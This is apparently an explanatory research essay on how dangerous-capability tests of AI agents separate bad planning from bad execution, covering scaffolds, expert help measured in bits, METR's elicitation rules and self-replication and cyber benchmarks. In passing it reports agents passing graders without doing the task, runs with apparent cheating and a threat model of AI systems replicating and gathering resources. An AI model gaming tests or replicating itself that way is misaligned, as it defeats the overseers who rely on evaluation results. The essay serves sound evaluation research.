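# Strategic Misjudgment and Execution Skill in Tests of Dangerous AI Agent Capabilities

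## What a failed test run can and cannot show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do something that would cause serious harm, such as attack a computer network or copy itself onto new machines. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and outside organisations often run their own. Many of the tests now use an agent, which is a language model that acts in a loop with access to tools. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a page. Software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before proposing the next action. The loop continues until the agent finishes or runs out of time or money.

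The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that supplies the prompts, tools and memory and controls the loop. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and model together. The guide also distinguishes a run's transcript, which is the full record of the agent's messages, actions and results, from its outcome, which is the state of things afterwards. For example, an agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

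Attacking a network is a long-horizon task in which many steps depend on earlier ones, so an early error can spoil later steps. An agent can fail because it follows a bad plan based on a false belief, or because it gets a command wrong halfway through a good plan. The outcome looks the same either way, but the two failures give different reasons to expect the next attempt to fail too.

### Why developers take comfort from failure

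Safety engineers often set out their reasoning in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The simplest such argument for an AI model is that it will not cause a harm because it is unable to. Failed test runs are the natural evidence for this inability.

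Companies have openly relied on this reasoning. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, said that the models' own limitations had so far given confidence that they were safe to deploy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored below the threshold for "Critical" capability on all four current tests of biological design, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. Anthropic likewise reported that Claude Opus 5 does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research because it is far from able to replace Anthropic's scientists and engineers.

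The argument no longer holds in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) said the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI had rated earlier models High, one level lower. Astra's system card confirmed the Critical rating in September.

A failed test run does not establish that a model lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI's card calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities" because other prompts, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold might bring out more. The blog ailabwatch had earlier objected to similar wording in the company's policy, arguing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that tests do give a lower bound but are meant to find an upper one. Evaluators try to narrow the gap through elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. In *Estimating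 Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), for example, researchers trained away a model's refusals, trained it further on material from the dangerous field, gave it tools and extra scaffolding, and let it choose among several answers. Only then did they judge that it fell short of an existing model that was itself below the High threshold.

A failed test run leaves room for objections to the claim that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers developers a checklist for such claims about cyber misuse. Its warning signs include the discovery that comparable methods have failed to bring out the full extent of a capability, and that the people who built a test assumed from the start that AI systems lacked the ability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) leaves open the objection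 that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might add a capability for stealth that the tested model did not have.

A model may have latent ability, which is skill that it does not show in a test because something else blocks it. Poor judgment about what to attempt could be one such obstacle. To test for this, evaluators have to be able to distinguish judgment from skill.

### Strategy, execution and world assumptions

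Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish strategy from execution in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using the example of an agent that books flights. Strategy is the choice of which subgoals to pursue, in what order, and when to change course. The agent's strategy might be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, then apply any discounts, then choose a flight based on cost and travel time. Execution is carrying out a chosen step correctly, such as reading the right figure from the baggage table.

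Suppose an agent plans a trip around a direct flight that the airline has dropped for the winter. The agent believes the flight still runs. This is a world assumption, a belief about the agent's situation that the plan depends on, whether or not the agent has checked it. Even if the agent compares every date and fills in every form correctly, it can't book a seat on that flight. This failure is strategic misjudgment, which means choosing or keeping a plan that could not succeed even if every step were done well.

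Strategic misjudgments and execution errors are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. The agent could have looked up the winter timetable, but it could also have made a mistake while doing so. If it never opens the timetable, the error is strategic. If it misreads a column and carries on, it has made an execution error, though the plan is just as certain to fail. Whether it should have noticed the oddity later and changed course is again a question of strategy.

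A claim that an agent "failed at execution" means little unless it also specifies the level of description, because a single step in one plan can require a plan of its own. For example, "apply any discounts" is one step in the flight-booking plan, but to complete it the agent has to find the loyalty programme, log in and check whether the points cover the fare. Some agents are built with these layers, with one model setting subgoals and another pursuing them. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-horizon agents, traces this arrangement to older work in which a manager program assigned goals to worker programs. In such a system, a step in the manager's plan may fail because the worker chose a bad plan for carrying it out.

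### A simple model of success

With those cautions, a small piece of arithmetic helps. Let q be the chance that the agent's plan is sound, p the chance that it carries out any one step correctly, and n the number of steps. Then

success = q × pⁿ

Take a task of 20 steps. The table gives the chance of success for two values of q and two of p.

| | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.2 | 7% | 16% |
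| q = 0.8 | 29% | 65% |

For the weakest agent, better planning alone adds about 22 percentage points and better execution alone adds about 9. Together they add 58, nearly twice the sum of the separate gains. The combined gain is larger because the factors multiply, so a sound plan helps more when the agent can carry it out.

A failure cannot always be divided between bad strategy and bad execution. The weakest agent fails in about 93 runs out of 100. In 29 of those runs, the plan is unsound but the execution would have been good enough. In 13, the plan is sound but an execution error ruins it. In the other 51, both faults are present and the run would still fail if only one were fixed, so there is no good way to say what fraction of the failure was due to strategy.

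The model also gives a rough estimate of how quickly better judgment would turn failures into successes. Each percentage point added to q, the chance of a sound plan, raises the success rate by pⁿ points, where p is the accuracy per step and n is the number of steps. On a 20-step task, adding ten points to q raises the success rate by 3.6 points at 95% accuracy per step and by 8.2 points at 99%. On a 100-step task at 95% accuracy, the same change adds almost nothing, because even a perfect plan would succeed in only 0.6% of runs. Better judgment therefore raises the success rate quickly only when execution is already accurate enough for the length of the task.

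*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists ways that evaluation can fail, including testing components separately when the behaviour that matters comes from their combination. The table shows a small example of this. An evaluator who repaired one weakness at a time would never see the agent exceed 30%, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it was far from dangerous.

The arithmetic rests on strong assumptions. Sinha and colleagues, who use the pⁿ part of the model to estimate how long a task an agent can finish, name two: every step has the same, independent chance of success, and the agent never corrects a mistake. Their own experiments contradict the constant chance of success. Accuracy per step fell as a task went on, and it fell further when the record of earlier turns contained more errors, though models that reason at length before answering did not show this sensitivity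 to past errors. An agent that notices a failed command and tries again can also finish a task despite poor accuracy per step. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding of errors a useful null model that the evidence has not confirmed. They cite a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Instead of the smooth decay that pⁿ predicts, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered.

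The model's assumption most likely to mislead here is that the plan and the steps are separate. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that in realistic tasks the number of actions and the accuracy of each can depend on the plan. Suppose an agent has two sound routes to the same goal, one with five steps that it gets right 90% of the time each and one with twelve steps that it gets right 99% of the time each. The short route succeeds in 59% of runs and the long one in 89%. An agent with good judgment about its own skills would take the long route, and its measured execution would improve although its skill had not changed. Where agents have such a choice, the formula understates the value of better judgment.

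### Ways to separate the causes

One failed run seldom shows why the agent failed, so experimenters change something and run the test again. They can give the agent a plan, carry out its plan for it, supply missing facts, allow more attempts or change the scaffold. All of these changes tend to give the agent help that the experimenters did not intend.

Handing the agent a sound plan sets q to 1. In the worked example, success would rise from 7% to 36%, and any remaining failures would be failures of execution. Sinha and colleagues built a task that separates planning from execution almost perfectly. The model is given a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn it receives one or more of those words and must look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary contains all the knowledge needed, so the task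 tests only execution. Planning and execution are harder to separate in ordinary tasks. An agent given a written plan also learns that each stage is possible, which is a fact about the world. If the plan is detailed, the agent also learns how to do each step, and it has less exploring to do, so n falls as q rises.

OpenAI's experts supervised Astra's search for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. By the company's account, a human researcher who works with an agent normally directs it, adds ideas, points it to a part of the target that the researcher knows, and keeps it out of dead ends. This help combines strategy and fact, and OpenAI barred its experts from giving any of it.

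Giving an agent a plan can also hurt its performance. Chen and colleagues report that dividing a task into subtasks more elaborately sometimes produces guidance that does not fit what a step needs. If an agent still fails after receiving a plan, poor execution is the likely reason, but the plan may also be at fault.

If evaluators supply the execution, p becomes 1 and the success rate equals q, which is 20% in the example. They can supply it through a reliable tool or a person who carries out whatever the agent asks. But an agent given a tool made for one job can infer that somebody thought the job worth doing, and a helpful person may quietly put two muddled instructions in the right order. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) uses a more controlled version with three levels of scaffold. At the fullest level, the software performs every critical step. At the barest,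 the model does everything, and the weakest models' scores don't distinguish a wrong decision from a failure to write out the final records. The middle level handles the mechanical work and leaves the model to decide only whether to retry or skip when something breaks. It served as a diagnostic, helping to explain why weak models had scored zero at the barest level.

An experimenter can correct an agent's false assumption about the world by supplying the missing fact. If the flight agent is told that the direct service has stopped and then books a sensible connection, its planning and execution were both adequate once it knew the truth. But the experimenter chose which fact to mention out of everything the agent didn't know, and picking out the one that matters is a large part of good judgment.

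Sometimes an agent fails because it had no way to learn a fact it needed, and supplying that fact repairs the test. Anthropic describes tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the grading software checked one particular location. Anthropic also warns in its guide that when today's leading models never succeed over many attempts, the task is most often broken. Such a result therefore does not by itself prove that a model lacks the ability being tested.

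Repeated attempts can distinguish unlucky slips from a persistent mistake. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the weakest agent in the table makes a fresh plan each time, ten attempts raise its chance from 7% to about 52%. If it instead finds a sound plan on one task in five and makes the same false assumption every time on the others, its average on single attempts is still 7%, but ten attempts raise it only to about 20%, and more attempts would not raise it further. If pass@k stops rising early, this therefore suggests persistent misjudgment or a step that the agent cannot do at all. Repeated attempts can also give the agent help. If it remembers earlier attempts, it learns facts from each failure, and if evaluators pick out the successful attempt afterwards, they make a judgment that an agent working alone would have to make. Outside the laboratory, a failed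 attempt may also alert the defender.

### Crediting the model or the scaffold

Changing the scaffold is the easiest of these experiments to run and the hardest to interpret. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The paper argues that such a score is well defined only as a property of the whole agent, and that researchers are wrong to treat it as a property of the model.

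Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured the problem across 22 benchmarks. They estimated how far a ranking reflects lasting differences between the things ranked, on a scale from 0 to 1. For fixed pairs of model and scaffold the reliability was 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the benchmark. For the models alone it was 0.15 to 0.84. Adding tasks does little to help, and their formula makes the reason plain. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark approaches

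M ÷ (M + C/s)

where M is the variance between models, C the variance that comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and s the number of scaffolds in the test. The number of tasks has dropped out, and only more scaffolds can shrink the remaining error. On nine of the benchmarks testers had used just two or three. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

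A scaffold can change a model's score by several points and still account for very little of the variance in success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on 642 programming tasks under three scaffolds. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in success, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Yet one of the models scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower under one scaffold than under the others. Even larger gaps produce small shares of variance. If a model solved 45% of the tasks under one scaffold and 55% of the same tasks under another, the scaffold would account for only about 1% of the variance in individual passes and failures, though most evaluators would call a ten-point gap large. The scaffold had a clearer effect on token use (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes). Another of the models used twice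 as many tokens per solved task under one scaffold as under another.

Stronger models may depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The narrower range combines two models, so it is weak evidence for a trend, and the ten-point gap for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro is evidence against one.

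*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared scaffolds running the same model on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research from its code. Agents using the Codex CLI scaffold repaired the existing code directly 82% of the time, while agents using CORE-Agent did so 49% of the time and otherwise tended to rewrite it. On the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, direct repair succeeded in 96% of cases and rewriting in 68%. A scaffold can evidently affect which plan an agent chooses as well as how well it carries out the plan.

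Researchers rarely measure directly how much of a gain comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, as *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes. That paper varies the two independently on a fixed set of tasks. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers and found no controlled comparison that would settle how much long-horizon ability comes from the model. They consider this the most consequential open measurement problem in the field.

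## Measuring how much expert help an agent needs

In 2023 METR, a nonprofit research group then named ARC Evals, tested whether agents built on GPT-4 and Claude could gain resources and copy themselves. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) calls this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. Under the paper's definition, a system has this ability if it can make money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines, and recognise when a strategy has failed and adopt another.

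The researchers combined three language models with three scaffolds to make four agents, and gave each agent the same 12 tasks. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to tricking someone into giving up a password in a phishing attack. A human overseer watched the runs and overrode refusals but otherwise gave almost no help. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. Every agent found the password in the file system, but none completed any of eight harder tasks.

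Agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they consistently failed to overcome difficulties along the way. Kinniment and colleagues noted what went wrong in each run. One agent, asked to count the dogs in a picture, decided to train its own image-recognition model, which is a strategic error. Two agents, asked to make a program restart automatically, never started the scheduling service they relied on, which is an execution error. Another wrongly concluded that its login details for a telephone service were invalid and acted on this false assumption about the world.

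In the phishing run, the agent asked a second copy of the model to research the target but left out the target's university. The copy researched a different person with the same name, and the agent based its email on that person. The careless message had led to a second kind of error, a false assumption about the target, and the run would have failed even if the agent had done the later steps well.

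More than half of one agent's failures ended in a loop of repeated actions. Kinniment and colleagues suspected that small changes to the scaffold, the training or the randomness of the model's output might break such loops. They concluded that their agents were far from being able to replicate themselves, but that the tests set no upper bound on what the underlying models could do. The release version of GPT-4 had already completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, after OpenAI trained it further to be helpful and harmless.

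### Counting help in bits

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure how close an agent came to succeeding, which a list of causes does not show. They divided tasks into milestones so that a failed run could still show progress. They also had an expert choose among several actions that the agent proposed, and counted the expert's help in bits. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes one of DeepMind's tasks, in which the agent had to download an open-source web-browsing tool and adapt it to a language model already on the machine.

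A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂N bits. Suppose an agent proposes eight actions at each of 20 steps. The expert accepts the agent's first choice at 16 steps and picks a different action at the other four. If we treat the eight options as equally likely, each of those four picks supplies 3 bits, so the expert has supplied 12 bits.

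The number of bits also measures how much luck the agent would need to succeed without help. An agent choosing at random at those four steps would get all four right once in 4,096 (2¹²) attempts on average. Each additional bit of help needed halves that chance.

But 12 bits understates the help, because the expert also knew when to step in. There are 4,845 ways to choose four steps out of 20, so knowing which four to choose is worth up to 12.2 more bits. An agent that had to guess both which steps to rethink and what to do at each would lack about 24 bits of information.

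Counting expert help in bits also shows that an agent that scores zero may need little help. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials on replication tasks, such as setting up an open-source language model through a cloud account. If these had been independent attempts at a single task, an agent with a true success rate of 3% would still have failed all 100 about one time in twenty. A 3% chance is about five bits short of certainty, so a hundred straight failures are compatible with an agent that needs only about five well-chosen yes-or-no answers to succeed.

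Most of GPT-4o's runs completed some substeps, such as logging into a remote machine. A few passed the automatic grader without doing the task. In one, the agent had set up a web server with the right interface but no language model behind it. Automated milestone checks can also wrongly pass incomplete work. OpenAI's test set also included simplified tasks with hints, but the card gives a single replication score and does not show how much the hints helped.

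One bit of expert help carries the same amount of information whether it identifies a direction or fixes a command, but an agent working alone can need many more steps to find the direction. A broken command usually produces an error message at once, so each try takes about one step. If one of eight versions of a command works, an agent trying them in random order needs 4.5 tries on average. If the eight options are directions of attack that each take 50 steps to explore, the same search takes about 225 steps. An agent with a limited number of steps can often find the right command by trial and error, but it may run out of steps before it finds the right direction.

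Some corrections also help for longer than others. Telling an agent that it is searching the wrong machine may fix everything that follows, while an agent that writes careless commands may need correcting at every step. Two agents could therefore each need 12 bits of help even though one has nearly all the skill it needs and just a few bad ideas about where to go, while the other constantly makes mistakes carrying out its plans. The total is much more informative if evaluators also record what each bit was for.

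Choosing among proposals works only if one of them is good. If an agent wrongly believes that a machine is unreachable, all eight of its proposals may avoid that machine. The expert then has to write an action, which counts as more bits of help the less likely the agent was to propose it.

Relying on experts' choices can also overstate how much help an agent needs, because experts steer towards routes they would take themselves. According to the essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, models might do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating human demonstrations. That point is about training, but it also applies here, because an expert may use several bits to steer an agent away from an odd route that would have worked.

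### Failures that look fixable

In its guidelines for elicitation, METR (2024) instead sorts failures into three categories by how easily someone could remove them. "Spurious" failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, are easy to fix and are weak evidence about ability. "Real" failures have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have an easy fix for the task at hand, but that fix may cause problems on other tasks.

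Errors of judgment appear in all three categories.

| Category | What evaluators do about it | Example of poor judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Repair the run or count it as a success | Assuming that a task that seems too hard must contain a mistake |
| Real | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then let remaining failures stand | Misjudging the cost of different approaches, sometimes too high and sometimes too low |
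| Tradeoff | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on practice tasks and let the rest stand | Pursuing an unpromising strategy for too long |

METR decides whether a bad habit of judgment is spurious largely by how consistent it is. The same error should recur, mostly in the same direction, and an attentive person with no special knowledge of the field should be able to spot and correct it. For example, if an agent always assumes that a human will finish the job, one sentence in the prompt may be enough to correct that assumption. Similarly, METR treats a lack of general facts, such as today's date, as spurious because evaluators can add them to every prompt, but it treats a lack of facts specific to one task as real.

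Some strategic misjudgments look much less reassuring than others when we measure how much expert help it would take to fix them. A false assumption about the world can ruin every run and still be easy to correct, while errors that vary from run to run may ruin fewer runs but be much harder to fix.

Evaluators could easily abuse the freedom to repair runs, so METR separates practice from testing. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said in episode 34 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that evaluators first remove spurious failures on a set of development tasks and then run the agent on the test tasks. The guidelines allow further repairs during testing, and outside reviewers can check in the transcripts whether evaluators followed the rules.

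METR described the scheme as informed guesswork. It had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as expected. In the overview of its evaluation resources, METR warned that misclassified failures could make the estimate of a model's ability too high or too low.

METR ran into this difficulty in 2024 when it tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. METR could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities in the time it had. The model reasoned and planned well, a little work on the scaffold had improved its results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. A METR researcher roughly estimated, based on earlier models, that a small effort would fix about half of the failures METR classed as spurious.

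An invented example shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 runs out of 100, and evaluators class 50 of the 80 failures as spurious. The success rate is 20% if none of those 50 can be fixed, 45% if half can, and 70% if all can. Even the 70% figure could be too low, because a better scaffold might rescue some of the other 30 runs, or too high, because a repaired run may fail again later. METR's guidelines let evaluators either continue a run after the repair or count it as a success, but continuing it is more informative.

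METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) showed how much a scaffold can improve an agent's choices. METR's basic scaffold did not bring out the abilities of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, so the group switched to one called Triframe. At each step, the model wrote a plan, proposed three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it, and rated all six. The scaffold ran the command with the highest average rating. Including commands that ignored the plan gave the agent a way to abandon a bad plan. Triframe resembles DeepMind's method of having an expert choose among proposals, except that the model made the choice.

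Triframe improved DeepSeek-V3's results significantly. The agent reached a 50% success rate on tasks that took human experts about 30 minutes. It still got caught in loops, invented outputs and made arithmetic mistakes that led it to misread its scores. METR speculated in its summary that much more elicitation would not change the results significantly, but wrote later in the report that further elicitation might unlock significant capabilities. The improvement from Triframe makes the second view more plausible.

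By 2026 METR also had to decide whether to count successes that involved apparent cheating. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it estimated the model's 50% time horizon, meaning how long a human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. As eWeek reported in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted runs with apparent cheating as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

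### Planning and execution in the tests of o1

In a December 2024 joint report on o1, the successor to o1-preview, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tried to treat planning and execution as separate skills (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The UK institute listed nine areas of cyber skill, including attack planning, defined as the ability to identify the steps of a complex attack, and attack execution, defined as the ability to carry out long tasks that need several skills. Experts rated how difficult each task was in each area it tested.

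The institutes nevertheless reported a single result for planning and execution combined. The agent was competent at tasks suited to a technically minded person with no security training, but it failed every task at or above apprentice level, defined as one to three years of professional experience. This combined result does not show whether o1 chose the wrong steps or carried out the right ones badly.

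The definitions would have made a clean division difficult anyway, because they include strategy in the "execution" of a long task. The UK institute acknowledged a similar problem across its whole set of tasks, where weakness in one area could hide adequate skill in another. It used some single-area tasks to reduce this problem, but its two examples concern finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and neither isolates planning.

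The institutes drew no strong conclusion about o1's planning and execution, and they did not claim to have found the upper limit of its cyber abilities. They had tested one type of agent for a limited time, and the early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but said that a version more suited to using tools might do better.

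These results are now mainly of historical interest. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published in April 2025, reported that neither model reached OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

### Testing the parts of self-replication

If an agent's failure at an early step hides its skill at later ones, evaluators can test each skill separately. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark, does this for self-replication. Evaluators can then learn whether an agent could copy a model onto a server, even if it could never obtain a server by itself.

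An agent may pass every component test and still be unable to replicate itself. Suppose the process has five components, and the agent succeeds at each in one attempt out of five. If evaluators allow ten attempts and require one success, the agent has an 89% chance of passing each test. Its chance of getting all five right with one attempt at each is 1 in 3,125. Retrying would greatly improve that chance, but only if the agent could detect failed components without the evaluators' help.

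A component test also gives the agent a clean starting point. Kinniment and colleagues supplied accounts for most of their tasks because their agents often failed to create them. In a full run, an agent has to obtain its own login details, keep them and pass them on correctly. The agents in the study were bad at this and often left the details out of messages to other copies of the model.

The component tests also do not test much of the agent's strategy, because an instruction to copy a model onto a server provides part of the plan. Expert-written subtasks in tests of network attacks provide similar help.

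*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tests more of an agent's strategic judgment. Its agents receive an ordinary operational goal, such as keeping a service running, and access to files, manuals and logs. To reach the milestones, an agent has to judge whether the service needs attention, decide to replicate, make a working copy, and check that the copy solved the original problem. A test of copying alone would cover only making the working copy. But the milestones still come in sequence, so the test can't show whether an agent that sees no reason to copy itself could do so.

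An agent that fails a component test may still be able to complete the whole task, because it may find a way around the missing skill. For example, if it cannot open a new account, it may be able to use one it already has.

It also matters what evaluators count as the whole task. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* treats making a copy as a complete achievement. In the threat model it attributes to DeepMind and other researchers, copying is one part of a longer loop in which an AI system earns revenue, acquires resources, replicates and improves itself. A system could copy itself reliably but be unable to pay for the machines its copies need.

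### Tests with and without hints

Evaluators can also keep the task whole and vary how much they tell the agent. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents on simulated networks with no hints and with two increasing levels of hints. Some tasks involved breaking into web applications, and others involved post-exploitation, which is what an attacker does after gaining a foothold in a network.

On the web tasks, the first level of hints raised the average chance of at least one success in three attempts by about 12 percentage points, and the second level added only about 3 more. The researchers inferred that finding the right endpoint, the address where an application accepts a particular kind of request, was one of the main obstacles. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, improved from 28% without hints to 47% with the first level.

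After the initial break-in, by contrast, the second level of hints helped more than the first. The researchers concluded that agents needed hints about specific vulnerabilities, as well as knowledge of the network's layout, to successfully attack the machines they could reach.

The order of the hints may explain part of that difference. Suppose a task has two obstacles, and an agent has a 20% chance of overcoming each. Without hints it succeeds 4% of the time. A hint that removes one obstacle raises this to 20%, and a second hint that removes the other raises it to 100%. The second hint adds 80 percentage points and the first adds 16, so the second appears five times as valuable, whichever obstacle it removes. Evaluators would have to give some agents only the vulnerability hints to find out whether the layout of the network matters less than the vulnerabilities.

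This effect makes the web task result more persuasive, because the first hint helped more even though the order favoured the second. The result still doesn't show whether the agents had poor strategy or poor execution. An agent may miss an endpoint because it looks in the wrong places or because it searches the right place badly, and the hint helps in both cases. Even with the first hint, GPT-5.5 failed all three attempts on more than half of the web tasks. The second hint added little on average, which suggests that many of the remaining failures had causes that more information did not remove, such as difficulty in carrying out the attack.

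## Experiments that supply or improve the plan

A hint about a network gives an agent facts about its target as well as part of a plan, so researchers can't easily tell which the agent lacked. Harmless tasks allow cleaner experiments because researchers can write out the whole correct plan or the whole environment in advance. Two groups have given models a plan and measured what still went wrong. A third group made each step trivial to carry out and improved how the agent chose its steps.

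### Keeping a running total

The running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues is the cleanest of these experiments. Its dictionary assigns each of 100 words a value between −99 and 99. If "river" is 40 and "chair" is −15, a model that receives "river" on its first turn and "chair" on its second should answer 40 and then 25.

The researchers ran the task on seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first sum right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

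Models could look up words or add pairs of unrelated numbers almost perfectly over long runs, but they struggled when they had to carry a total from one turn to the next. How long they stayed accurate also depended on what each turn required. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) gave Qwen3 models of the same sizes a counter that only went up by one, and they tracked it accurately. The paper attributes the difference to the extra work in the running sum, which requires a lookup and a two-digit addition on every turn.

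### The horizon formula

When the plan is sound, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, where p is the accuracy per step. Sinha and colleagues define the horizon length H as the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At a success rate of s = 0.5, a per-step accuracy p of 99% gives a horizon H of 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 ÷ (1 − p), so halving the error rate about doubles the horizon.

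Small gains in accuracy per step can therefore produce large gains on long tasks. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy doubles the horizon, and a gain half that size, from 99.5% to 99.75%, doubles it again. Sinha and colleagues point out that METR's time horizons, which had been doubling about every seven months, could keep growing exponentially even as improvements in accuracy per step shrank.

The same arithmetic matters for tests of dangerous capabilities. In a hypothetical attack of 300 steps, an agent with a perfect plan succeeds 5% of the time at 99% accuracy per step and 55% of the time at 99.8%. The agent's judgment is the same in both cases, and a short test would barely detect the improvement in its execution.

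Leading models in 2025 had long horizons on the running sum if they could reason before answering. Sinha and colleagues gave them many words in a single turn and searched for the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Putting s = 0.8 into the formula gives roughly one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Without written reasoning, even the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six steps.

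### How earlier errors affect later steps

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant. A horizon of 15 steps would correspond to a constant accuracy of about 95.5%, but Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on its first turn, so its accuracy must have fallen in later turns. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. The growing length of the conversation might itself make the task harder, or the model's own mistakes might lead to more mistakes.

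To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a perfect record, the smaller models were less accurate than on turn one, so length alone does reduce accuracy somewhat. Planted errors reduced it further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy with a long, correct record, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since the likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

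Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to those answers. Removing old turns from the conversation also helped models that did not reason, which suggests that a scaffold can sometimes provide the same protection. Asking models to recheck their totals was less reliable, because they made new mistakes while checking.

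Reasoning does not always provide this protection. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect attempts at a problem and told them to check each attempt before writing a new solution. Performance typically dropped by 10–20%. On a set of difficult competition problems, Qwen3-32B fell from 65% to 41% after seeing one wrong attempt. Telling models that the attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. The drop was much smaller for the strongest models. Across four sets of competition problems, GPT-5 lost at most about six percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro about four.

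The two results may differ because a wrong attempt gives a model an approach to copy, while a wrong total gives it only a number. Cheng and colleagues used a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. The new solutions were closer in structure to the failed attempt than solutions written from scratch were. An agent that reasons well might therefore ignore an earlier slip but still tend to follow an earlier plan.

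Smaller studies support the idea that seeing its own failures is particularly harmful to a model's performance. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), a small coding model scored 6.1 percentage points lower when shown its own failed program, but seeing correct solutions to other tasks did not lower its score. The harm disappeared in the largest model tested, which had 7 billion parameters. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that open-weight models repeated wrong answers from the conversation, even ones researchers had picked at random, and became more susceptible as the mistakes accumulated.

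### The dispute over long puzzles

Sinha and colleagues designed their task partly in response to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The Apple researchers gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and made each one steadily larger. Accuracy eventually collapsed to nearly zero on every puzzle. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

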